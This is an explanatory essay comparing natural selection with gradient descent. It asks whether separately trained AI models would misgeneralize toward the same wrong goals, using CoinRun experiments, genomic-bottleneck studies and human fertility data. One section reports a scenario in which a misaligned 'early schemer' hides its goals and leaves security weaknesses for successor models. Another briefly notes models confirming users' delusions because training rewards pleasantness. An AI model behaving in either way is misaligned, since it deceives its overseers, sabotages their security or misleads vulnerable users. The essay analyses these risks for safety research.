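# Differences between natural selection and gradient descent, and whether AI models will share the same wrong goals

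## What it means for AI models to share a wrong goal

Natural selection and gradient descent both produce capable systems through many small changes, without anyone designing each part. Natural selection produced the human brain, and developers use gradient descent to train almost all current AI models. Writers on AI safety often compare the two because natural selection has already produced one highly intelligent species, and we can observe what that species ended up wanting.

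Throughout human ancestry, natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness (hereafter "genetic fitness"), which is how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies that its relatives carry. Yet humans around the world pursue many other things, such as good food, reputation and art, in broadly the same way. Some writers infer from this that if developers train many AI models alike, the models may all come to pursue the same wrong goal.

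The human case alone is not enough to support the conclusion. It shows that a process can miss its target, but the same process might miss in a different direction the next time. Ten wrong clocks share an error if they all run five minutes fast, but not if each drifts in its own way. The human premise also needs qualifying. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that individual humans differ a lot in their values. An engineer who wanted a species that reliably pursued one outcome would count that variety as a bad sign.

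### How the two processes work

Natural selection acts on populations whose members differ in their genes. Members whose genes help them survive and breed leave more offspring, and those genes become more common. For example, a rare gene variant might darken the fur of mice that live on dark soil, making them harder for owls to see. If carriers leave 11 surviving young for every 10 that other mice leave, then in the simplest model, a variant that 1 percent of the mice carry at the start will spread to half of them in about 48 generations.

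Selection shapes motives in the same way. A gene that makes mice fear open ground can spread because fearful mice survive, even though the mice know nothing about genes. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the same online supplement, gives a human example. Looking friendly helped early humans survive, and genes for real friendliness were a simple way to make people look friendly.

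Gradient descent trains a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that hold what it has learned. The developer runs the network on some examples, measures its error, and computes for each weight how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. All the weights then shift slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats.

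A toy network that multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, shows the arithmetic of gradient descent. With *w* = 1 and an input of 2, it outputs 2. If the correct answer is 6, the squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The update subtracts a small fraction of the slope, here 0.05, which moves *w* from 1 to 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Large models have billions or trillions of weights, and the same kind of step adjusts all of them at once.

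Natural selection and gradient descent both respond only to results under the conditions that occurred, so neither tests what the mouse or the network would do under other conditions.

### How a model can learn the wrong goal

A learned goal is the goal a trained system actually pursues, even if its developers trained it for a different one. Misgeneralization occurs when the learned goal matched the intended one only in training, and the system competently pursues the learned goal in new conditions.

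The standard small example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) used reward to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still skillfully reached the end of the level but missed the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. They also found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

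In the original levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward, so the reward could not favor either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behavior in training and different behavior outside it. In one of its examples, a model learns from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but their predictions differ on adversarial code that the training data did not cover.

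Something must still break the tie. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, discusses a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in the top-right area. At least three goals fit that training equally well:

- get the cheese;
- go to the top-right corner, and once there get the cheese;
- get the cheese if it is in the top-right corner, and otherwise avoid it.

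The network learned the second. Kokotajlo attributes this to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, and says that predicting these preferences is more an art than a science.

Whether models share wrong goals therefore depends largely on where the tie-breaking preferences come from. Separate models should tend to make the same mistake if these preferences come from features that nearly all neural networks share, but their mistakes should differ if the preferences come from a particular architecture or from chance in a training run. The CoinRun results show that data matters too, since a modest change in where the coins were placed replaced a wrong goal with the right one. Two developers who placed the coins differently would have produced agents with different goals.

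Researchers are still working out how far a training process determines the result. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 new environments, and treats predicting behavior from the pipeline as an open problem. Forecasts for larger systems vary widely. Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters estimated how likely it was that pursuing positive reinforcement would feature prominently among the goals of a single imagined future model. Their answers were 50, 5 and 20 percent. These estimates don't show whether two such models would have the same goals, because a goal can be hard to predict and still come out the same every time.

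### Systematic and idiosyncratic misalignment

Misalignment is systematic when different models depart from the intended goal in the same way and in the same direction, and idiosyncratic when the departure differs from model to model. Real models could easily show both, so it helps to think of each model's misalignment as the sum of a systematic part and an idiosyncratic part. This sum is only an illustration, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between goals.

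Picture the intended goal as a point and a model's learned goal as another point some way off. The arrow from the first to the second is the model's departure, and it is the sum of three smaller arrows:

*departure* = *b* + *d* + *r*

Here *b* is the same for all models, *d* is the same for all models from one developer, and *r* is specific to one training run. Assume *d* and *r* are independent and each averages to zero over many developers and runs. Let *B* be the squared length of *b*, and let *D* and *R* be the average squared lengths (the variances) of *d* and *r*. The average squared length of the whole departure is *B* + *D* + *R*.

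We can compare two models by taking the dot product of their arrows, which is large when the arrows are long and point the same way. On average, only the parts that the two models have in common contribute to the dot product. Dividing this average by *B* + *D* + *R* gives an expected similarity between 0, for unrelated departures, and 1, for identical ones.

| Pair of models | Parts in common | Expected similarity | With *B* = 4, *D* = 3, *R* = 1 |
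|---|---|---|---|
| From different developers | *b* | *B* / (*B* + *D* + *R*) | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| From one developer, separate runs | *b* and *d* | (*B* + *D*) / (*B* + *D* + *R*) | 7/8 = 0.875 |

A researcher who compared only one developer's models would find a similarity of 0.875 and could easily overestimate how far models in general agree. With both figures, the researcher could work out that 50 percent of the squared departure is common to all models, 37.5 percent comes from the developer and 12.5 percent from the run. Neither figure measures how far the models are from the intended goal. Halving *B*, *D* and *R* would bring every model closer to that goal but leave both figures unchanged.

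Independence is the weakest assumption in this account. Developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text, so some of what looks like one company's habit may belong in *B*.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split for the errors of single models, dividing error into squared bias, the consistent part, and variance. It found that variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or acted. That variance comes from chance differences between one model's repeated attempts at the same task, whereas *R* concerns differences between separately trained models. A model could therefore make the same mistake on every attempt without any other model making it.

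### Why shared goals matter for early warning

Whether AI models share a wrong goal affects whether humans would get early warning of a dangerous model. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned model that has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future and should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. Waiting helps such a model only if some successor is willing to further its goals and either takes power or prepares the way for a later model to do so. If the model expects successors to share its goals by default, it has reason to stay quiet, and perhaps to leave weaknesses in the developer's security for them to use. If it expects them to have different goals, it gains much less by waiting, and may act early, fail and so alert its developer. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a question on the forum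 LessWrong, argues for this second outcome and claims that developers could make shared goals very unlikely through modest changes to a model's structure and random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Redwood Research suggests changing the training data between generations for the same purpose, but considers it hard to know how likely shared goals are by default. It also suggests that a model expecting no help from its successors could reveal its misalignment to humans in return for compensation. The model's choice depends on its beliefs about its successors, which may be mistaken.

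### What experiments can measure

Researchers can only infer a model's learned goals, by asking the model for its preferences, watching its behavior in new conditions, or examining its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. Kokotajlo distinguishes the goals a system presents to others, the goals that best describe its behavior, and the goals it represents internally as criteria for choosing between plans. These can differ. For example, a company may sincerely profess a humanitarian mission, rule out options that plainly conflict with it, and then choose the most profitable of the remaining ones.

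Each way of measuring a model's goals has limits. A model's stated preferences may reflect what training taught it to say. The same behavior can fit different goals. In CoinRun, an agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level act alike until someone moves the coin. Activations may show that a network represents an idea without showing that the network pursues it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points to limits on how well past behavior can predict an agent's decisions in new conditions, although knowing how the agent models the world can help.

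These gaps also affect comparisons between models. Two models may score as similar because they share a goal, or because the test was too narrow to distinguish two different goals. They may score as different only because each model's answers vary by chance. A model may also pursue different goals in different contexts, in which case the measured similarity would depend on which contexts the researchers tested. Kokotajlo and his two colleagues each thought such variation was at least 80 percent likely to be a prominent feature of the model they imagined.

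### Two differences between evolution and training

Two differences weaken the inference from humans to AI models. Evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn, whereas gradient descent sets the learned weights directly. Humans also have nearly identical brains, while AI models differ in architecture and data. The agreement among humans may therefore come more from their similar brains than from the selection that produced them. If so, humans are a better guide to repeated runs of one developer's training recipe than to models from different developers. The expected similarity between repeated runs is (*B* + *D*) / (*B* + *D* + *R*), while models from different developers have only *B* in common.

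## Humans and genetic fitness

### What people pursue instead

Humans evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better. The same tastes now lead many people to overeat. Sexual desire once led fairly reliably to children, but people who use contraception can satisfy it without having any. High status probably helped early humans find mates and allies. People still seek it in fields such as chess or poetry, where success does little to increase how many descendants they have. In each case people want the thing for its own sake, so they keep wanting it even when it no longer helps spread their genes.

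What people want can differ widely from what would maximize their genetic fitness. Some sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort. A man who cared only about genetic fitness would try to do the same, but very few men do.

The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her childbearing years. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace its population. Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026) puts the European Union's rate at 1.34 for 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001. South Korea's rate rose in 2025, but only to 0.8, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In an abstract that appears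 in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that humanity is probably already below replacement. The UN's central projection is that this will happen in about two decades, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* notes.

The decline is widespread, but its course varies by country. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries that separates a worldwide component from each country's own trend. The worldwide component peaked in 1978, and national trends, 219 of which are downward, now drive the decline. Africa's fertility rate is still 4.0 births per woman, according to the Pew Research Center. Fertility is only a rough guide to genetic fitness, because parents who concentrate on two children may end up with more grandchildren than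 parents of six. But this hardly explains why many people who could afford children choose to have none.

### Why nearly everyone has the same drives

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) explain why humans should have nearly the same mental equipment even though every person's genes are different. Their argument concerns complex adaptations, which are traits with many interdependent parts that spread because they helped their bearers or their bearers' relatives reproduce. The clearest examples are the body's organs, but Tooby and Cosmides argue that much of the mind also consists of complex adaptations, such as a mechanism for detecting and responding to a partner's infidelity.

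A complex adaptation needs hundreds or thousands of genes to work together, and can fail if even one doesn't fit with the rest. But sexual reproduction keeps breaking up combinations of genes, because each child receives a random half of each parent's. If the necessary genes varied a lot from person to person, hardly anyone would have the full set, and those who did would rarely pass it on. Each generation can rebuild the adaptation only if nearly everyone carries nearly all of the genes.

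A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that an adaptation needs 20 genes, that half of all people carry each one, and that carrying one gene has no bearing on carrying another. The chance that a person has all 20 is 0.5 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about one in a million. If 90 percent of people carry each gene, the chance rises to about 12 percent. Larger sets of genes need to be closer still to universal:

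| Share of people who carry each gene | Chance of having all 20 | Chance of having all 100 | Chance of having all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | almost zero | almost zero |
| 90% | 12% | 1 in 38,000 | almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A rare combination of genes is also unlikely to be inherited intact. If each of 20 genes is present in half the population, about one person in a million has all 20. If that person has a child with an average partner, and the child takes each gene from one parent or the other at random, the child has a 75 percent chance of getting any particular gene but only a 0.3 percent chance of getting all 20. Natural selection can't preserve an adaptation that disappears so quickly. Instead, it builds complex adaptations in small steps, as each new gene spreads because it works well with genes that almost everyone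 already has.

Even the genes for male and female organs are nearly all present in everyone. If only men carried the genes for male organs and only women carried those for female organs, their children would inherit a jumble of both. A single gene on the Y chromosome switches between the two designs, while in alligators the temperature of the eggs does this.

The argument allows for other genetic differences. Traits that depend on one gene, such as the ability to digest milk in adulthood, can vary freely. Genes can also adjust a mechanism that everyone has. For example, all humans may have the same mechanism for aggression, but with a lower threshold in some people. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one made of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The difference in materials matters to termites, just as the differences in people's proteins matter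 to parasites.

Humans tend to depart from genetic fitness in similar ways because they have similar drives, and modern life has changed the effects of those drives for almost everyone.

Gradient descent does not force separately trained models into one design in this way. Training adjusts a network's weights to work with one another, and half of them never have to work with half of another network's, so a model with an unusual internal design can work as well as any other. Separate models may still turn out alike for other reasons, but the evidence for that has to come from studying the models themselves.

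### How much people differ

Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to the differences between people by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If the identical twins are more alike, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) puts the genetic share of variation in personality at about 30 to 60 percent. Growing up in the same home typically adds nothing to the similarity. The rest of the variation comes from experiences that family members do not share, chance and measurement error.

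*Political Attitude and Fertility* reports heritability estimates of 30 to 64 percent for political attitudes in different cultures. In an Australian study described in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, identical twins' conservatism scores had a correlation of 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even people with the same genes and parents can end up with noticeably different values.

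These figures do not contradict Tooby and Cosmides, because heritability measures the genetic share of the differences between people. Genes build legs, but the number of legs has a heritability of about zero because nearly everyone is born with two. A twin study would likewise fail to detect a drive that everyone had to the same degree. The genetic evidence since 1990 also fits their account. Schwaba and colleagues report that thousands of gene variants each affect personality very slightly, as one would expect if people differ through small adjustments to a common design. Small adjustments can still add up to large differences in what a person cares about.

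Culture adds more variation. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI safety, imagines a warrior from a society that prizes valor in battle and the enslavement of its neighbors. He might despise modern office life and see no sense in universal human rights. Yet modern readers can understand the motives of Homer's warriors, and the imagined warrior might adapt once he found that modern society offered other ways to win love, respect and power.

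Tooby and Cosmides draw a similar distinction between innate psychology, the mechanisms that all humans have, and manifest psychology, the thoughts and behavior that these mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. Hunger, sexual desire and the wish for status are part of innate psychology, while a person's politics, religion and preferred number of children are largely part of manifest psychology. Misalignment in human drives is therefore mostly systematic, while misalignment in learned values varies much more from person to person.

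A goal that an AI model learns through gradient descent looks more like a person's learned values than an inherited drive. If so, the part of human psychology that best matches a model's goal is also the part that varies most.

### A concept that ancestral humans lacked

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, gives another reason why the failure to value genetic fitness is so widespread among humans. He argues that no ancestral human had the concept, so nobody valued it. Natural selection can act only on traits that vary, so it could not favor people who valued genetic fitness more. It could only strengthen desires for things that people could recognize, such as food, sex and their own children.

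Language models, by contrast, learn from text that discusses honesty, kindness and what developers want from AI, so a model can represent the intended goal before its developers start rewarding it for pursuing that goal. If the model sometimes acts on this idea and earns reward, gradient descent can strengthen the tendency. The cause that Pope identifies in humans would then be absent.

The usual reply is that knowing about a goal does not make anyone care about it. Nate Soares makes this point in a passage quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Humans can now work out how eating and sex serve genetic fitness, but they have not started to eat or have sex for that reason, and they invented condoms. A related reply is that early humans did have concepts close to genetic fitness, such as their number of grandchildren, but selection did not make them value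 grandchildren above comfort, curiosity and status.

The second reply is stronger. Humans learned about genetic fitness long after selection had shaped their drives, and selection has had little time to favor those who act on the knowledge. Soares's example shows that a new idea does not necessarily redirect old drives, but it is weaker evidence about training that rewards a model for acting on an idea it already has. Humans were always familiar with the idea of grandchildren, but a strong desire for them may have done little to increase fitness if early humans could not plan well enough over decades to act on it.

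Even if Pope is right, models may still share a wrong goal. A language model that can represent what its developers want can also represent what a human grader would approve of, which is the same ambiguity as with the engineer's labels. If models tend to pursue the grader's approval, they could all make the same mistake. Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a shared error, but gives no reason to expect models' errors to differ.

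### Whether humans are misaligned at all

Sotala objects to the premise that natural selection had a single target, which humans missed. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until industrial soot blackened some cities. Dark moths then became common there because they were harder for birds to see. When the air cleared, most moths were pale again. Selection favored different colors at different times, and in his view fitness only measures how strongly it favored them.

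By that standard, humans have kept most of the goals that selection gave them. They still want food, sex and status, and Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which only 22 percent of people had no children and wanted none. He also points out that limiting family size is not new. Some forager societies practiced infanticide, and foragers have tended to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Low birth rates today might therefore come from an old tendency to adjust family size to circumstances.

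Critics reply that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and demanding pregnancy. Cheap contraception can therefore change how many children people have even if their desires stay the same. The moth example is also inconclusive. Selection favored dark wings and later pale ones because each, at the time, helped the moths leave more offspring.

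Cannell argues that humans are one of evolution's great successes. He estimates that human genes exist in more than 10,000 times as many copies as those of a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproduction, he would expect traces of earlier civilizations that died out for that reason, and there are none. He acknowledges that this evidence is biased, since a species that had died out could not study the question. He also notes that some people consciously try to have many descendants, and that their genes would spread if other people had too few children.

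A commenter on Cannell's essay replies that selection favors genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbors, but slightly reduces everyone's fertility, will spread through the species even if it eventually drives the species to extinction. By this relative measure, humans fall far short whenever they knowingly pass up chances to have more children. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

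This dispute is about whether to call the human outcome a failure, and it doesn't weaken the evidence that people share common drives. Sotala's case depends on those drives, since he thinks people in very different societies pursue the same basic things. If he is right, the lesson for AI is more hopeful, because models with similar training might share the goals that their training actually rewarded, including good ones.

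Nearly all humans have similar drives, and those drives serve genetic fitness less well in modern conditions than they once did. People therefore tend to depart from genetic fitness in the same direction, but by different amounts, and the few who set out to have as many descendants as possible hardly depart from it at all. So it is too strong to say that all humans have the same wrong goal.

### Billions of people, one species

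Pope also objects that the human species evolved only once, while billions of people have each learned their values over a lifetime. He therefore thinks that human learning is much stronger evidence about AI than human evolution is. He roughly estimated that human learning had 60 percent of the weight in his views on how training shapes goals, and evolution 4 percent. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

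The billions of people are also less informative than they seem, because they all come from one species with nearly the same brain design. The sum of arrows used earlier for AI models makes this clear. Let *b* now stand for the departure that every intelligent species would share, *d* for the part specific to one species, and *r* for the part specific to one person. A researcher who tries to estimate *b* by averaging over *n* people has an expected squared error of

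*D* + *R*/*n*

Adding people shrinks only the second term. With *D* = 3 and *R* = 1, as before, the error is 4 for one person and almost exactly 3 for eight billion. Sampling one individual from each of ten independently evolved species would reduce it to (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. Real species share ancestors and so are not fully independent, but humans alone provide no way to estimate *D*.

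## A genome that builds a learner compared with weights set directly

### Two chains of causes

How much humans can teach us about AI depends on whether training gives a model its goals in a way similar to how selection gave humans their values. Selection affects a person's values only indirectly. It changes which genes are common, and those genes guide the growth of a brain with particular learning rules and reward circuitry. The learning rules govern how experience changes the connections between neurons, and the reward circuitry responds to things such as sugar, warmth and praise. Experience then shapes what the person values. For example, a child who is praised for winning at chess may come to love the game.

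The chain for an AI model is shorter. Developers choose the training data and the training objective, which is the measure of error or reward. Gradient descent uses these to set the weights, which determine how the model responds to a given input, apart from any randomness in how it picks its words.

- **Humans:** selection → genome → learning rules and reward circuitry → (with experience) values
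- **AI models:** data and training objective → weights → behavior

Two learning processes shape humans, with each brain's learning taking place inside the slower process of natural selection. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope describes how the two fit together in most animals. Each animal learns throughout its life, and what it learned is lost when it dies. The next generation has a slightly different mix of genes because some animals had more young than others. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for every step of selection. Humans pass on some of their learning through culture, but every child still has to learn it afresh.

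Developers run something like the outer process when they test training recipes on small models and keep what works. But most of the learning happens in one long run, and they keep the resulting model. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune the recipe for its 2023 model GPT-4 as it did for the final training run.

The two-level structure also complicates the usual story about contraception, in which selection trained humans in the ancestral environment and they were then tested in the modern one. Pope objects that people alive today learned in the modern world, so he sees ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same learner on different data. This describes learned values well, but the reward circuitry came from the older environment, which is why sugar tastes good even to a child who has never gone hungry.

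### What evolution adds once the learner is known

Suppose we knew everything about a person's reward circuitry, learning process and environment. Pope argues that evolution would then add no further information about that person's values. Selection could influence them only by shaping the learner, and we would already know what the learner was like. In the notation of probability,

*P*(values | learner, environment, evolution) = *P*(values | learner, environment)

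where *P*(A | B) is the probability of A given B, and "learner" covers both the reward circuitry and the learning process. If someone could assemble a baby atom by atom to match an ordinary one, and both had the same upbringing, we should make the same predictions about both, even though only one of them had ancestors.

The equation is sound, but nobody has a full description of human reward circuitry. Until someone does, evolution is still useful for making guesses about it. For example, a biologist who knew only that sugar was scarce and nourishing could guess that people like sweet food.

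Pope's argument also concerns one person's values, whereas shared misalignment concerns how similar individuals are to each other. People have similar drives because they have similar learners. Evolution made those learners similar, because sexual reproduction keeps complex adaptations nearly universal. The corresponding question for AI is what would give separate models similar learners and similar experience.

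The same reasoning applies to training. Once we know a model's weights, we learn nothing more from its training history about how it will respond to a given input. So Pope's equation alone does not distinguish evolution from gradient descent. They differ in how much learning remains once the genome or the weights are set. The brain still has nearly all of its learning to do, while a trained model's weights already contain most of what the model will ever learn.

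### The genomic bottleneck

A genome also holds far less information than a brain or a large model. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four types, so it takes 2 bits to record, and the whole genome takes about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

A list of all the connections in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, would be even larger, at an estimated 10<sup>15</sup> bits or more (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

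| | Approximate size | Compared with the human genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 750 megabytes | 1 |
| Weights of Llama 3.1 405B | 810 gigabytes | 1,080 times |
| List of connections in the human cortex | 125 terabytes | 170,000 times |

The genomic bottleneck is the limit that a small genome puts on how much of its wiring a brain can inherit. It hardly affects the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so it must supply rules for growing them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" can wire a grid of any size.

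These sizes do not measure how much information a goal needs. A small part of 750 megabytes is plenty to encode a taste for sugar, which a receptor on the tongue can detect. A desire for grandchildren is harder to build in, because the brain learns the concept of a grandchild after birth, and genes have no direct access to learned concepts. Gradient descent can act directly on concepts that a network has already learned.

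### Simulating the bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the effect of a bottleneck by forcing artificial networks through a small "genome". One network, the p-network, performs a task. A much smaller one, the g-network, plays the part of the genome. Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of binary digits, and the g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The procedure repeats a short cycle:

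1. Train the p-network on its task for several steps.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's weights as well as it can.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation, and start again.

The researchers then measured how well the p-network performed with the approximate weights, before any further training. This performance corresponds to an animal's ability at birth.

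In a test on handwritten digits, the p-network had about 600,000 weights and the g-network about 2,000. The p-network recognized 94 percent of digits at "birth", compared with 10 percent for random weights and about 98 percent after full training. With a genome about 1,000 times smaller than the network, it still recognized 79 percent. On a harder set of color photographs, the score was 76 percent with a genome 92 times smaller than the network, compared with 89 percent after full training.

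The result most relevant to goals came from a simulated cheetah that earned reward for running forward quickly. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble along on the cheetah's head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks that had passed through a genome about a fifth of their size learned only conventional gaits. These networks also adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50 percent, because the ordinary networks first had to unlearn odd gaits that worked badly under stronger gravity.

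Here the bottleneck acted as an inductive bias. Several gaits fit the reward, and compression removed the strange ones. This somewhat supports the idea that a narrow channel makes outcomes more alike, although the published learning curves average only four training runs. It also suggests that a wider channel leaves more room for unintended solutions.

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation differs from biology in two ways. It uses gradient descent for both the learning and the simulated evolution, and it copies trained weights back into the genome, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. The researchers argue that the net effect is still similar to the effect of natural selection, which can make a skill innate over many generations if it favors animals that learn the skill quickly.

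### Evolving the starting point

Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez separated evolution from learning in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2026). They treated a network's starting weights as its genes. In each generation, every network trained by gradient descent for a while, and the three that performed best afterward became parents. Their offspring received the parents' starting weights with small random changes, so nothing a parent had learned passed to the next generation.

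One task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks could balance it for only about 5 steps before further training, no better than untrained ones. Yet when shown random pole positions, they pushed in the same direction as successful networks more often than chance would explain. In another task, networks learned facts about plants and animals. An unevolved network needed about 1,600 passes through the data, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed about 150.

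Evolution also changed the order of learning. Ordinary networks distinguished plants from animals first and birds from fish later, whereas highly evolved networks distinguished all the categories at the same time. Selection on starting weights can therefore change a learner's inductive bias while adding little visible ability before training.

For comparison, the researchers trained some networks to balance the pole by gradient descent alone and others by selection alone, acting directly on the weights. Both kinds balanced it perfectly and tended to push in the same direction, though with different amounts of force. On this simple task, the two methods found similar solutions when both acted on the weights. The unusual learners appeared when selection acted on a starting point and gradient descent trained the networks from there.

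The networks in the preprint have no genomic bottleneck, since offspring inherit a value for every weight. One reviewer called this implausible as a model of heredity and asked for a control in which networks go through the same cycles without selection. Without that control, it is hard to know how much of the faster learning came from selection. Another reviewer noted that earlier researchers had used nearly the same method, and suspected that the results depend heavily on how much training each generation receives.

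### Whether a wider channel makes goals more varied

Yudkowsky and Soares use the bottleneck to explain some of the kinder human drives, such as honesty. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that early humans had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Their genes had no room for a complete guide to lying, and actually caring about honesty was a simpler solution. A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce honest-sounding speech in many other ways. Gradient descent also favors simple solutions to some extent, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that it "casts a far, far wider net".

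Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training is unlikely to reproduce human drives. Whether models will also differ from one another depends on how often training produces each kind of goal, as well as on how many kinds are possible. A wider channel can allow more kinds. Suppose that a narrow channel allows 10 goals, all equally likely. Two separate runs will then match 10 percent of the time. If a wide channel allows 1,000 equally likely goals, they will match only 0.1 percent of the time. But if 90 percent of runs arrive at the same one of those 1,000 goals, two runs will match at least 81 percent of the time, much more often than with the narrow channel.

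A narrow channel such as a genome also doesn't guarantee that learners will have the same drives. All animals have genomes, but their drives differ greatly between species. Male lions, for example, routinely kill cubs fathered by other males. Humans resemble one another because they share a gene pool, and a small genome would not make two separate species alike. A narrow channel favors simple drives, but different learners will end up with the same ones only if one simple solution is clearly better than the rest.

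The wider-net argument is therefore good evidence that AI models could differ from humans, but weaker evidence that they will differ from one another.

### Whether a shared training signal gives shared errors

Direct adjustment of the weights may instead make models' errors more alike. Selection can leave a harmful habit in place for thousands of years, because a useful mutation must first arise and then spread as its carriers have more young. Gradient descent starts to correct an error as soon as it appears in training. The errors that survive long training are therefore mostly ones that the training signal rewards or does not test. If two developers use the same faulty signal, both of their models should learn the errors it rewards.

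A toy network with two inputs shows how far this argument holds. The network multiplies each input by a separate weight and adds the results. In training, both inputs are always 2 and the correct answer is 6, but the grader mistakenly marks 7 as correct. Two training runs differ only in their starting weights.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Final weights | 1.75 and 1.75 | 2.25 and 1.25 |
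| Output when both inputs are 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Output when the inputs are 2 and 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Both runs learn the grader's mistake exactly. But the two inputs are always equal in training, so every update changes both weights by the same amount, and the initial gap between them never closes. The runs disagree as soon as the inputs differ. One input could stand for the coin in CoinRun and the other for the end of the level.

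A shared signal thus gives shared errors where the signal is wrong. Where it is silent, inductive bias and chance still decide the outcome.

The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* gives an example of the first kind. Language models sometimes confirm a distressed user's delusions, which the essay attributes to training that rewards models for being pleasant to talk to. Any developer who rewards pleasantness risks producing models with this fault.

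The essay compares developers to dog breeders, who choose which behavior to reward and in what surroundings. Most dog breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions were mostly bred for aggression. This fits the idea that rewarding a behavior produces it. Gradient descent should match what is rewarded more closely than breeding does, because it adjusts each weight in a useful direction, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. The comparison also suggests that models might come to differ if their developers reward different things, just as breeds differ because breeders want different dogs.

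### Lifetime learning and identical copies

People's experiences make them less alike. Even identical twins differ noticeably in personality and politics. A developer can run millions of copies of a model with the same weights, so every copy starts with everything the model learned in training. The copies can differ only through context, meaning the text they are working on, or through memory, such as saved notes from earlier sessions.

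This is a strong reason to expect copies of one model to share misalignment. They share all three parts of the sum of arrows used earlier, including *r*, the part specific to one training run. A million copies provide only one sample of *d* and *r*, so a researcher who averaged over them to estimate *b* would have an expected squared error of *D* + *R*, the same as with a single copy.

The argument does not extend to separately trained models. Each has its own *r*, as each person does, and the lack of lifetime learning after training does not remove it.

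### Three ways to match evolution with training

Predictions about AI based on the human case depend on which part of AI development corresponds to the genome. Writers have proposed several counterparts, and each implies a different pattern of agreement among models' goals.

In one analogy, a model's weights are its genome, training is its evolutionary history, and a conversation is a lifetime. A model can learn from a conversation, for instance by picking up a user's tastes, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless it has a memory system. On this view, a model is a species and its running copies are clones. The copies should have even more similar drives than humans do, while separately trained models could differ as much as separate species.

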